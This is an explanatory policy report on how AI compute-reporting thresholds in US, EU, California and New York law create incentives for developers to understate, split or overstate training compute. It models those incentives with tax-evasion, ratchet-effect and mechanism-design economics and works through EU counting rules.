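# Disclosure incentives when compute reporting can trigger restriction

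## What is reported about compute, and what a report can lead to

Compute reporting requires AI developers, cloud providers and owners of specialised chips to tell a government how much computing power they use or hold. A US executive order of October 2023 contained the first legal threshold of this kind, and the European Union, California and New York have since written similar thresholds into their AI laws. Governments use the reported figures to identify the few AI models that may be capable of serious harm, if possible before their release. If a report can lead to a licence requirement, a refusal or a delay, a firm may prefer to understate its figure, divide the work or move it abroad. The strength of this incentive depends on the legal consequences of the report.

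### The quantities and who knows them

Training an AI model means running a very large number of arithmetic operations on data to gradually adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters). These operations are usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, and training compute is the total for the whole run. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP/s the car's speed.

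*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives an example. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the time, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10,000 chips need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP and about a year to reach 10^26. Real runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, though newer chips are several times faster.

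There are two common ways to calculate total training compute. One uses the size of the model and its training data. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data, so a model with 400 billion parameters and 4.2 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP. The other multiplies the number of chips, the running time, the top speed of a chip and the share of that speed the run achieved. Heim and Koessler found no standard method in use. They thought the exact choice mattered little while the largest runs were growing fourfold each year. That is reasonable for a regulator who wants to identify the largest runs, but less so for a firm whose total is within a few per cent of the threshold.

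The developer knows most of these figures. It plans the run, pays for it and keeps the logs, so it can estimate the total compute in advance and calculate it closely afterwards. Many developers rent their chips from a cloud provider. The provider's billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but the provider often cannot see what the customer ran on them. The owner of a data centre knows its chip holdings (the number and type of chips) and how the chips are connected. Chips connected closely enough to work on a single training run form a cluster. Chip sellers' records show where the chips first went, but little about their later use.

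A third-party report is a report on a developer by one of these other record-holders. Heim and Koessler say one advantage of compute is that a cloud provider could confirm a customer's usage without disclosing proprietary details. US policy has moved gradually towards using such records. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, mentioned a draft Commerce Department rule on American cloud firms that serve foreign AI developers, and a US rule of November 2026 deals with remote access to chips.

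The US order set a separate reporting threshold for clusters, at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 320,000 A100s. A cluster of that size, running at full capacity, would reach 10^26 FLOP in under twelve days. The government could therefore use cluster reports to identify who was able to train a very large model, and training reports to identify who was doing so or planned to.

### Why governments ask for the figure

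Interest in compute comes from scaling laws, the observed regularity that a model's prediction errors fall as developers train it with more compute, data and parameters. The model's practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites GPT-3, an early large language model, where arithmetic ability stayed near zero in the smaller versions and then rose sharply at around 2×10^22 FLOP. Compute is therefore only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it is even less reliable as a guide to how dangerous the model is.

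The advantages of using training compute as a measure are mostly practical. A developer can estimate it before training starts, but can't test the model's abilities until the model exists. Compute is also inexpensive to count. Because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold excludes universities and small firms without a separate exemption.

The main weakness is that the capability a given compute total indicates changes over time. The same article reports an estimate that better training methods are worth a doubling of compute about every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a developer could match an earlier model with one-sixteenth of the compute, and a fixed threshold would miss models that its drafters meant to catch. Heim and Koessler add that some models trained with little compute may be dangerous and some trained with a lot may be harmless. Both works conclude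 that a threshold should serve as a first filter to identify models for officials to examine more closely. Such a filter is useful to a regulator because it can lead to further action, which is also why a developer may want to avoid it.

The laws largely agree on which compute to count. After the main training run, called pre-training, developers improve a model by fine-tuning it on narrower data or by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for good outputs. Legislators have preferred to count the compute used for this later work. Heim and Koessler would exclude it because in their data it usually came to about 1% of pre-training compute and at most about 14%, apart from one small robotics model, and because developers and their customers do this work so often that recounting would be a nuisance. They also acknowledge that such enhancements can improve a model as much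 as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Including the later work can decide whether a law applies. Adding 14% to a pre-training run of 9.5×10^25 FLOP brings the total to 1.08×10^26, which is above a threshold of 10^26.

### The laws

The table covers the main laws that use a training compute threshold. Heim and Koessler describe the duties under the US order and the EU AI Act. The entries for California and New York follow the statutes, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

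| Law and its state in December 2026 | Reporting threshold | Who reports | What follows from crossing | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | 10^26 FLOP | Companies developing the model | Notice to the government of current or planned training; reports on security and safety tests | None in the order itself |
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10^25 FLOP | Provider of the model | Notice to the European Commission; evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
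| California SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | 10^26 FLOP | Developer; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Published model report and safety framework; incident reports within 15 days; regular risk summaries | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (takes effect 1 January 2027) | 10^26 FLOP | As in California | Much as in California, with incident reports within 72 hours; also a filed disclosure statement and a fee | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing statement |

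The executive order was based on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make demands of industry for national defence. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, and no federal law has replaced it with a general duty to report compute.

In the EU, a model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to present "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission's enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web's "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...". For a firm with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, far above anything in the American statutes. The European threshold is also ten times lower than the American one, and which of the two is right is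 still disputed. If training runs grow fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler measured up to 2024, the gap equals about twenty months of growth.

California's law covers anyone who has trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, or has begun training one and intends to use that much. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A covered developer with less revenue must still publish a short report on the model and disclose critical safety incidents, but it is not subject to the law's fines.

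New York copied most of this. The law firm Cooley's comparison, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), reports that Governor Hochul signed one version in December 2025 and a much-amended one on 27 March 2026. The amendments lowered the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million and removed a yearly independent audit. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the filings. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), that office has opened registration, which large developers must complete by 1 January. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a unit on 17 November to lead enforcement.

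Other states are passing similar laws, but the federal government may override them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state to enact a law of this type. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a bill that would override state AI laws for three years. In mid-November, StateScoop still called the federal preemption proposal, the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft. Cooley points out that the state laws remain in force until Congress or a court acts.

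The California and New York laws both use compute to decide whom they cover, yet neither requires the developer to file the number. California's list of contents for the published report includes the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. New York's disclosure statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, although the new office may add to the form. A developer that judges itself to be under 10^26 FLOP files nothing, so the state has no figure to check. Under-reporting can mean giving a figure below the true one or giving none when one is due, and in these states it would mostly be the second. The California legislature seems to have seen this problem. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year and consider whether outsiders could verify that a given developer or model falls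 within them.

### Three links between a report and a restriction

A restriction here means any licence requirement, refusal, delay, cap or withdrawal that an authority imposes on the reporting firm's activity. This excludes fines, because they punish a failure to report or comply, while a restriction can fall on a firm that has reported truthfully. A report can lead to a restriction in three ways.

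With an automatic link, crossing the threshold imposes a duty without any official having to decide anything. Most of the entries in the table work like this. The duties take staff time and create some exposure, but they leave the developer free to train and release its model. New York comes closest to an automatic restriction. Under section 1428 of its act, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the office's costs. The requirement is worded like a licence but works as a registration, because the section sets no test for the developer to pass and gives the office no express power to reject a complete statement. The daily penalty for not having a current statement adds up to $365,000 over a full year, less than 0.1% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large.

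When the link between a report and a restriction is discretionary, an official decides what happens next. The European Commission has the widest discretionary powers. It may ask a provider for information, evaluate the model itself and, if it finds a serious risk, require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that the Commission may also designate a less compute-intensive model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. Staying under 10^25 FLOP therefore protects a European provider less than it seems to. New York's office can write new rules on reporting and publication, a power that California did not give its own agency, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

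When officials have discretion, a company can't easily estimate the consequences of reporting because it has to guess what they will do. The executive order, for example, formally required only information. But when the reporting began in January 2024, the White House adviser Ben Buchanan told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", and that companies had to meet that bar. A developer could reasonably have wondered what would happen to a model whose results fell short.

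Later reuse means using data gathered for one purpose for another. California allows its attorney general and its Office of Emergency Services to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after strongly considering the risk to trade secrets and security. New York goes further. Its office may send incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies at its discretion, and must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue the developer. Both states exempt these reports from public-records requests, which keeps them from competitors and the press but not from other agencies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports over a platform that financial regulators already operate.

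These sharing clauses cover incidents and risks rather than compute totals. But a total filed as a statistic could be shared in the same way, and a firm has to consider that before filing.

Reports can also be reused more slowly, when those from the whole industry shape the next law. California's legislators intended this. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise describes disclosure as groundwork. This plan is sensible when nobody yet knows which rules are needed, but it gives developers a reason to be less candid if they expect candid reports to lead to stricter rules, even where current law requires very little of them. That reason is weaker than a developer's fear of a refusal for its own model, because one firm's report affects future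 policy only slightly and the new rules would also apply to its rivals.

### Avoidance and evasion

A developer can escape these consequences lawfully, through avoidance, or unlawfully, through evasion. A firm avoids a rule by staying outside its scope. It might end a training run at 9×10^25 FLOP, or keep a model out of New York, whose act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in that state. A firm evades a rule by concealing that it falls within the scope, for instance by leaving a month of training out of its compute count. Penalties deter only evasion, so a regulator can reduce avoidance only by changing the rule's scope or the consequences of falling within it.

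Heim and Koessler regard compute as fairly hard to circumvent because a developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a less capable, and so less risky, model. This reasoning works well for a developer who actually trains a smaller model, which might even count as a success for the law, but it doesn't address a developer who trains the same model and underreports the compute used.

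Legal definitions determine whether a given manoeuvre is lawful avoidance or evasion. California and New York count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 FLOP threshold, so a developer cannot avoid it by moving work from pre-training into those later stages, and leaving that work out of the total would be evasion. Similarly, the affiliate rule prevents a firm from getting below the $500 million revenue threshold by placing its model in a subsidiary. When such a clause closes a lawful route, the firm can comply or break the law, and its choice will depend on its chances of being caught and how burdensome compliance would be.

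Compliance is currently a fairly light burden. Most duties now in force are transparency obligations, and none of the laws in the table requires a developer to get official permission to train or release a model merely because it has crossed the threshold. New York's legislators removed the one clause that might have worked as a ban, which prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) finds no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release in California. The text of SB 53 notes that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law added little to what they were doing, and such firms gain almost nothing by hiding a training run.

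Developers gain more from hiding compute when reporting it has harsher consequences, and there are signs that the consequences may grow. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for some weeks, according to a Lawfare analysis that October. In September Governor Newsom ordered California's agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors placed inside companies and emergency shutdown of models. The recommendations are due on 16 November, according to Moses. None of this changes what a developer must report about compute today. But a run that starts now may finish under different rules, and a developer will also consider those rules when deciding what to disclose about it.

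## Calculating when truthful reporting pays

A developer that expects its report to bring a restriction will compare the losses from reporting with the losses and risks of concealing. Economists have studied a similar choice since 1972, when Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published a model of income tax evasion in which understating income is a gamble. The same approach gives a simple condition for when a developer does better by reporting its compute truthfully.

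### From tax returns to compute reports

In Allingham and Sandmo's model, a taxpayer knows her income and the tax office does not. She chooses how much to declare and pays tax at a fixed rate on that amount. With some probability the office investigates, discovers her full income and charges a higher penalty rate on whatever she left out. Suppose the tax rate is 30% and the penalty rate is 60%. Each undeclared dollar saves 30 cents if nobody investigates and costs an extra 30 cents if somebody does, so hiding the first dollar pays whenever the probability of an investigation is below 50%. In general, the taxpayer declares everything only if the probability multiplied by the penalty rate is at least the tax rate. If she dislikes risk, she hides less once hiding pays, but this condition stays the same.

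In compute reporting, a possible restriction takes the place of the tax. The choice is also closer to all or nothing, because a developer gains little by understating its compute unless the reported figure falls below the threshold.

Reporting truthfully has an expected cost of c + rL, where c is the cost of the paperwork, r is the probability that the report leads to a restriction, and L is the developer's loss from that restriction. Concealing has an expected cost of e + p(F + L). Here e is the cost of the concealment itself (separate accounts, altered logs, less efficient training), p is the probability that the authority detects it, and F is the fine. Truthful reporting pays when

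c + rL ≤ e + p(F + L).

The developer incurs e whether or not anyone discovers the concealment. L appears in full on the right because the formula assumes that an authority restricts every developer it catches concealing a run, but only some of those that report. Solving for p gives (c + rL − e) / (F + L) as the lowest detection probability at which reporting pays.

### The example developer

The example developer has an annual turnover of $30 billion and plans a training run of 2×10^25 FLOP under a law with a reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Its paperwork costs are small enough to ignore, so c = 0. The restriction it fears is a three-month delay that would cost $200 million, and it thinks a truthful report has a 50% chance of causing one. The expected cost of reporting is therefore $100 million. These inputs are invented for illustration, and a real developer's figures could be very different.

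Suppose concealment costs nothing and the maximum fine is $1 million, the ceiling for one violation of California's SB 53. (That law would not cover this run, which is below 10^26 FLOP, so the fine only illustrates a low ceiling.) A developer that is caught loses $201 million in total, so reporting pays only if p is at least 100/201, or about 50%. With a fine of $900 million, 3% of turnover under the AI Act, the loss is $1.1 billion and reporting pays if p is at least about 9%.

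| Change to the starting case | Detection needed, $1 million fine | Detection needed, $900 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| None (r = 0.5, L = $200 million, e = 0) | 50% | 9% |
| Concealment costs $30 million | 35% | 6% |
| Chance of restriction falls to 0.1 | 10% | 2% |
| Restriction costs $2 billion | 50% | 34% |
| Detection leads to restriction only half the time | 99% | 10% |

When the fine is negligible and concealment costs nothing, the required detection probability is almost equal to r, so the regulator has to detect concealment about as often as it restricts developers who report. L appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels, so a tenfold increase in the cost of the delay doesn't change the first column. A large fine lowers the required detection probability, but by less as L grows, because a $900 million fine is a weaker deterrent when reporting could lead to a $2 billion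 loss.

The value of r also differs between developers. A sensible authority will restrict dangerous models more often than harmless ones, and a developer knows its own test results before it reports. If those results lead it to expect a restriction with a probability of 0.9, the small fine will induce it to report only if the detection rate reaches about 90%. A developer with a harmless model and an r of 0.1 will report once the rate reaches 10%. At any detection rate between these two, the authority receives the report on the harmless model but not the one on the dangerous model, which it needs more.

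The calculation depends on the developer's own estimate of r. If officials rarely restrict anyone but a developer believes they do so half the time, the developer will behave as if r were 0.5. Publishing how often reports have led to restrictions could correct that belief, with little downside if the true rate is low.

The last row of the table removes the assumption that detection always brings a restriction. If the authority treats a concealed run as it would have treated a reported one, the developer's only added loss from concealment is the fine. With a $1 million fine, detection would then have to be almost certain for truthful reporting to pay. Most of the deterrence in the starting case comes from the delay that is certain to follow detection, so an authority that seldom imposes this delay would need a much larger fine.

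### The ratchet effect

An authority that learns from a developer's first report may set harsher terms for its next training run. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The classic example comes from planned economies, where a factory that exceeded its production target could expect a higher one the following year, and so had a reason to produce less than it could.

In *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985) analysed a planner who cannot commit in advance to how she will revise the terms. The 1983 version sets out the model in detail. A factory is either efficient or inefficient, and only its managers know which. In each of two periods, the planner offers a payment that depends on output. She wants to keep payments low, because raising the money has a cost to society, but she must offer enough to keep an inefficient factory operating.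 An efficient factory can meet the same terms at a lower cost and keep the difference. If it produces a lot in the first period, the planner learns that it is efficient and takes that surplus away in the second.

The efficient factory therefore weighs the profit it gives up by holding back now against the surplus it protects later. Freixas and colleagues show that it reveals its efficiency if the future matters little to it or the two kinds of factory are very different, since imitating the other kind is then expensive. If the future matters more, it may imitate an inefficient factory always or sometimes. The planner can get information by paying a higher first-period bonus than would be best in a single period. In some cases she does better still by setting first-period terms that only an efficient factory can accept, even though in a single period she would have wanted both kinds to operate.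 But in a related model, Laffont and Tirole (1985) show in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* that no first-period scheme leads every type of firm to reveal itself.

The ratchet adds a future cost, G, to truthful reporting. Suppose that either a report on the current run or detection would lead the authority to impose terms that cost the example developer another $100 million on later runs. The detection probability needed for truthful reporting to pay then rises from 50% to 66% with the small fine and from 9% to 17% with the large one. G is largest if the authority sets terms for each firm separately. It is smaller for an industry-wide rule, although one report has more influence on the rule when only a handful of firms train models of this size.

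A promise not to tighten the terms would reduce G, and Freixas and colleagues point out that a planner always prefers to be able to commit herself. They suggest that planners generally do not because the promise may not be believable, a successor may not feel bound by it, and specifying the terms for every eventuality is expensive. The planner may also obtain new information and want to use it. These difficulties apply at least as strongly to AI, where a regulator expects the technology to change and laws can be as short-lived as the American reporting order. Freixas and colleagues thought the effect reached well beyond central planning, giving the example of an efficient firm whose regulator lowers its permitted price over time.

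### When a larger declaration earns a larger quota

So far the developer has had an incentive to report too little compute. The incentive reverses if an authority limits everyone's compute and bases each firm's allowance on its declared current use. If the example developer's allowance were 80% of its declared compute, truthfully declaring 2×10^25 FLOP would force it to cut back to 1.6×10^25. Declaring 2.5×10^25 would give it an allowance of 2×10^25, so it would not have to cut anything.

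The same kind of calculation applies to overstatement. Suppose the extra allowance is worth $50 million, and a developer caught overstating loses it and pays a fine. With a $1 million fine, overstating pays unless detection is at least 98% likely. With a $900 million fine, a detection probability of about 5% is enough to make overstating unprofitable.

The European Union's emissions trading scheme, which began in 2005, gave firms an incentive of this kind. It limits carbon dioxide emissions from power stations and factories by issuing tradable allowances. Governments gave most of the first allowances away, using emissions data that the firms had supplied, largely voluntarily and under severe time pressure. Ellerman and Buchner (2006), in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, note that firms had a reason to report a higher figure wherever the data were uncertain. The first verified data showed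 that emissions in 2005 were about 80 million tonnes, or 4%, below the allowances issued to the same sites. As countries released their figures in April 2006, the price of an allowance fell from €29.20 to €13.35 in four days.

Some firms had reduced emissions in order to sell allowances, so this surplus does not prove that firms overstated their emissions. Ellerman and Buchner calculated that for there to have been no reduction at all, the original figures would have to have been inflated by 5% in the fifteen older member states and 12% in eight eastern European ones. They considered both unlikely as an average. Officials had compared the submissions with other information where they could, and firms had an interest in objecting to a competitor's inflated claim. As far as Ellerman and Buchner knew, nobody had done the empirical work needed to prove a bias. The case is good evidence that the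 incentive existed, but weaker evidence of how far firms acted on it.

A later phase of the same scheme provides firmer evidence of strategic behaviour. A plant lost some of its free allowances if its activity fell below certain levels. Branger, Ponssard and colleagues (2015), in *EU ETS free allocations and activity level thresholds*, used data from individual cement plants and found that producers facing low demand made extra clinker, the main ingredient of cement, to stay above these levels. They put the excess in 2012 at 6.4 million tonnes, or 5% of EU output. The response was strongest in countries in economic crisis, especially Spain and Greece, according to the working-paper version. Better checking of reports would not have helped, because the plants had actually produced the clinker they reported.

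Actors can also increase the real quantity before anyone measures it. A 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, limits a group of refrigerants called HFCs, and China's limit depends on its activity in 2020 to 2022. CCR's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020) reported that some Chinese producers hurried to build HFC plants before that period to compete for larger quotas. To guard against later changes to baselines, UNEP's *Decision XV/19* asks a country that wants its baseline revised to identify the years it considers wrong, supply new figures and explain the error. As with HFCs, a compute quota based on future holdings would give developers a reason to buy chips early or to run training jobs of little value. An authority could reduce this problem by choosing a baseline year that has already passed,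 but it would then depend on records kept for other purposes.

### Testing the assumptions

Allingham and Sandmo's taxpayer knows the probability of an investigation, but neither a developer nor the regulator knows p, because compute-reporting laws are too recent to have produced a record of how many concealed runs are discovered. A large fine makes this uncertainty less important. If the example developer believes only that p is between 10% and 40%, the $900 million fine makes reporting worthwhile at every value in that range, while the $1 million fine does not make it worthwhile at any of them.

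The formula also treats e and p as separate, although a developer can spend money on concealment to reduce its chance of detection. Suppose p is 12% when the example developer makes no special effort. With the large fine, concealment then has an expected cost of $132 million, so reporting, at $100 million, is cheaper. If spending $30 million would halve p to 6%, the total expected cost of concealment falls to $96 million, slightly less than the cost of reporting. Larger fines make such spending more attractive, so one effect may be that developers hide their runs better.

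Fines have practical limits as well. If p were only 5%, the example developer would report only if the fine reached $1.8 billion, or 6% of its turnover, which is twice the AI Act's ceiling. At 2%, the fine would have to be $4.8 billion. Legislatures and courts are reluctant to impose penalties far out of proportion to a failure to report, and a firm cannot pay more than it has. Percentage fines also do little to deter a small firm with a valuable model. For a developer with a turnover of $500 million and the same $200 million at stake, the AI Act's maximum would be about €15 million, and the chance of detection would have to reach roughly 46% to make it report. A lower fine for those who confess, which Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed in 1994, changes the calculation without raising the maximum.

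Reputation can add to the penalty without any change in the law. If customers and investors would withdraw business worth $500 million from a developer that had deceived a regulator, the detection probability needed with the small fine falls from 50% to about 14%. This works only if they learn of the deception and care about it. A developer with few competitors may lose much less.

Employees may raise p even if the regulator does nothing. A large training run involves engineers, accountants and managers, and any of them may talk. If 50 people know about a concealed run and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. With ten people, it is about 10%. Staff who own shares, fear dismissal or consider the reporting rule pointless may be far less willing to speak. If each person's chance is only 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 50 exposes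 the run falls to about 5%. A developer could also tell fewer people, but that would probably make the run harder to manage and so increase e.

People also pay more tax than the basic model predicts. The US Internal Revenue Service audits well under 1% of individual returns, and its usual penalty for a substantial understatement is 20% of the unpaid tax. If only those numbers mattered, almost everyone would evade. Yet the agency estimates that taxpayers pay about 85% of their tax voluntarily and on time. One reason is that the audit rate understates the risk of detection, since employers and banks independently report many kinds of income. Some people may also overestimate the risk, and others pay because they think they should.

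It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI developers. A company can ask lawyers to estimate p and F, and its managers may feel obliged to act on the answer, as an individual taxpayer would not. But the people who prepare and sign a report may face personal consequences that the company's calculation omits, and some of them will refuse to sign a false one. A regulator can reasonably expect some developers to report even when the inequality favours concealment. It would be unwise to expect this of the developers facing the most severe restrictions, because they have the most to gain from concealment.

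### AI regulation as mechanism design

The inequality predicts what a developer will do under a given set of rules. Mechanism design is a way to work backwards from the behaviour a regulator wants to rules under which people with private information will choose that behaviour out of self-interest. Researchers have recently begun to apply it to AI regulation.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator that wants to keep non-compliant providers out of the market without driving out compliant ones. Each provider pays a fee to enter and chooses a licence. The licence sets the maximum price the provider may charge, based on how its system performs on test data. The regulator designs the licences so that a non-compliant provider cannot expect to recover the fee, while a compliant provider can expect to make a profit. Non-compliant providers therefore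 stay out, and nobody has to prove that they are non-compliant.

They prove that such licences exist only if the set of non-compliant results is closed and convex. Convexity means that any random mixture of two failing systems must also count as failing. Many ordinary requirements do not meet this condition. Suppose a rule requires an error rate below 20% for each of two groups of users. One model has error rates of 30% and 0%, and another has 0% and 30%, so both fail. A provider that switches between them at random has an average error rate of 15% for each group and passes, although it has improved neither model. If the regulator tightens the rule to exclude the mixture, it will also exclude some truly compliant providers.

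This framework does not transfer directly to compute reporting. Singh and colleagues assume that the regulator can observe only a system's outputs, and they regard rules about its internal properties as unenforceable. Training compute is not visible in the outputs, so enforcement depends on records such as a cloud provider's bills. But their condition that compliant providers must still profit is relevant. Making concealment more expensive does not reduce c + rL, and if that burden is too high, an honest developer may leave the market.

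deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, is closer to the reporting problem. A company declares the mix of situations in which it will use an AI system, and an auditor tests the system on that mix. The company would like to declare an easy mix. To discourage this, the regulator compares the declaration with the system's actual traffic and charges a penalty that grows with the square of the difference. In this model, making the penalty four times as heavy halves the limit on how far the declaration can depart from the truth. No finite penalty makes the declaration exactly true, however, because the benefit of a very small lie is proportional to its size while the penalty is proportional to the square. The numerical tests use only synthetic data, but this result follows from the algebra.

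A compute threshold makes small lies even more attractive. A developer with a run of 1.01×10^25 FLOP can avoid the whole expected cost of reporting by declaring 0.99×10^25. Suppose the fine were proportional to the compute left out, at a rate that would charge the example developer $900 million for hiding its entire run. The fine for this small understatement would be $9 million, and with the same r and L, the probability of detection would have to reach about 48% to deter it. With a flat fine of $900 million, it would need to reach only 9%, the same as for the example developer. However, a flat fine could also fall on an honest firm close to the threshold that made a counting error of the same size.

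## Understated and divided training runs

A developer may be able to avoid reporting a training run without moving any of it abroad. If its total compute is close to the reporting threshold, it may be able to stay below without reporting a false number, because the total depends on which computations it counts. A developer well above the threshold may instead divide the work among several suppliers so that none of them has a record of the whole run.

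### What belongs in the total

The AI Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training. A recital, or explanatory note, lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as parts of that total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain in more detail what counts. They do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

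Developers must generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning. They must also count the compute used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model), unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. A developer that merges several models, or starts from the weights (trained parameters) of an earlier one, must add the compute that went into those models.

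The Commission excludes from the total any compute that helped only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research and failed experiments whose results the developer discards. It also excludes safety tests and the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The first exclusion gives developers a reason to describe a large run as exploratory. An inspector can test that description by checking whether any weights or data from the run went into the final model, which is easier to establish than the engineers' intent.

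Leaving out data generation can make a compute total almost meaningless. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Producing each move took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP, and learning from it took about 10^11 FLOP. Counting only the learning would have captured less than 0.2% of the compute.

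Erben and colleagues would count AlphaGo Zero's games because they were useful mainly for training that program. But they would leave out synthetic data that could just as well train other models. They compare such data to text written by people, and point out that an auditor would struggle to tell which parts of a data set a machine had written. The Commission's rule on such data is stricter and closer to the recital.

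### One project under two counting rules

Suppose the example developer also plans a second, smaller model. The table shows its compute in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the reporting threshold is 10.

| Part of the project | Compute used | Counted under the EU guidelines | Counted under the experts' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
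| Private synthetic data that other models could use | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Training a reward model | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed experiments | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12.7 | 10.8 | 9.2 |

The total is 1.08×10^25 FLOP under the EU guidelines, so the developer must notify the Commission. It would not have to under the experts' proposal, which gives a total of 9.2×10^24. If the developer published its synthetic data, the EU total would also fall to 9.2×10^24. This would be a lawful way to avoid notification, but it would give competitors the data.

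Such choices matter less for the developer's main run of 2×10^25 FLOP, because at least half of its compute would have to be of a disputed kind for exclusions to bring it down to the 10^25 threshold. An article by Epoch AI, a research group, and writers from Google DeepMind puts the synthetic data for phi-4, a language model, at about 25% of its pre-training compute, and calls this relatively extreme. It also notes that the revoked US order did not count synthetic data at all. Many developers may face the question in Europe. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months.

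Distillation can remove far more from the total. It trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the Commission doesn't count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. A student trained with 8×10^24 FLOP could be below the threshold even if its teacher used 5×10^25. The student may be nearly as capable as the teacher. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute.

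It is less clear that a developer could use this to avoid notification altogether. The teacher needs its own notification if the developer places it on the EU market, which under the guidelines includes using it internally for processes essential to a product or service. Training a student might be such a process. The guidelines also treat a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model's life, and mention distillation in explaining why. According to a law firm's blog post, Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the guidelines count the original model's compute when determining whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model. That reading is hard to reconcile with the exclusion of the teacher's training, and a court may have to settle the question.

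### Estimates and disputed readings

Even when everyone agrees on what to count, the figure is an estimate. The Commission accepts any method that, in the developer's best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. An estimate of 9.9×10^24 FLOP could therefore be acceptable for a run that used 1.28×10^25. The margin would not help the example developer with its main run of 2×10^25 FLOP, for which the lowest acceptable estimate is about 1.54×10^25.

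The method used to estimate training compute can also determine whether a developer has to file. Erben and colleagues compared the two common methods for 23 models, one based on the chips used and the other on the model's size and data. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A developer that got 9×10^24 FLOP from one method and 1.26×10^25 from the other could choose the lower figure and file nothing. Erben and colleagues would require developers to calculate both and use the geometric mean, which here is about 1.06×10^25. This would give developers less room to choose, and a large gap between the two figures would give officials a reason to look more closely.

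To limit paperwork, their own proposal would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together use less than 20% of the compute, unless the authority asks for it. A run of 1.2×10^25 FLOP with 19% left out would be counted as 9.7×10^24. They accept errors of this size because compute thresholds are usually a factor of ten apart.

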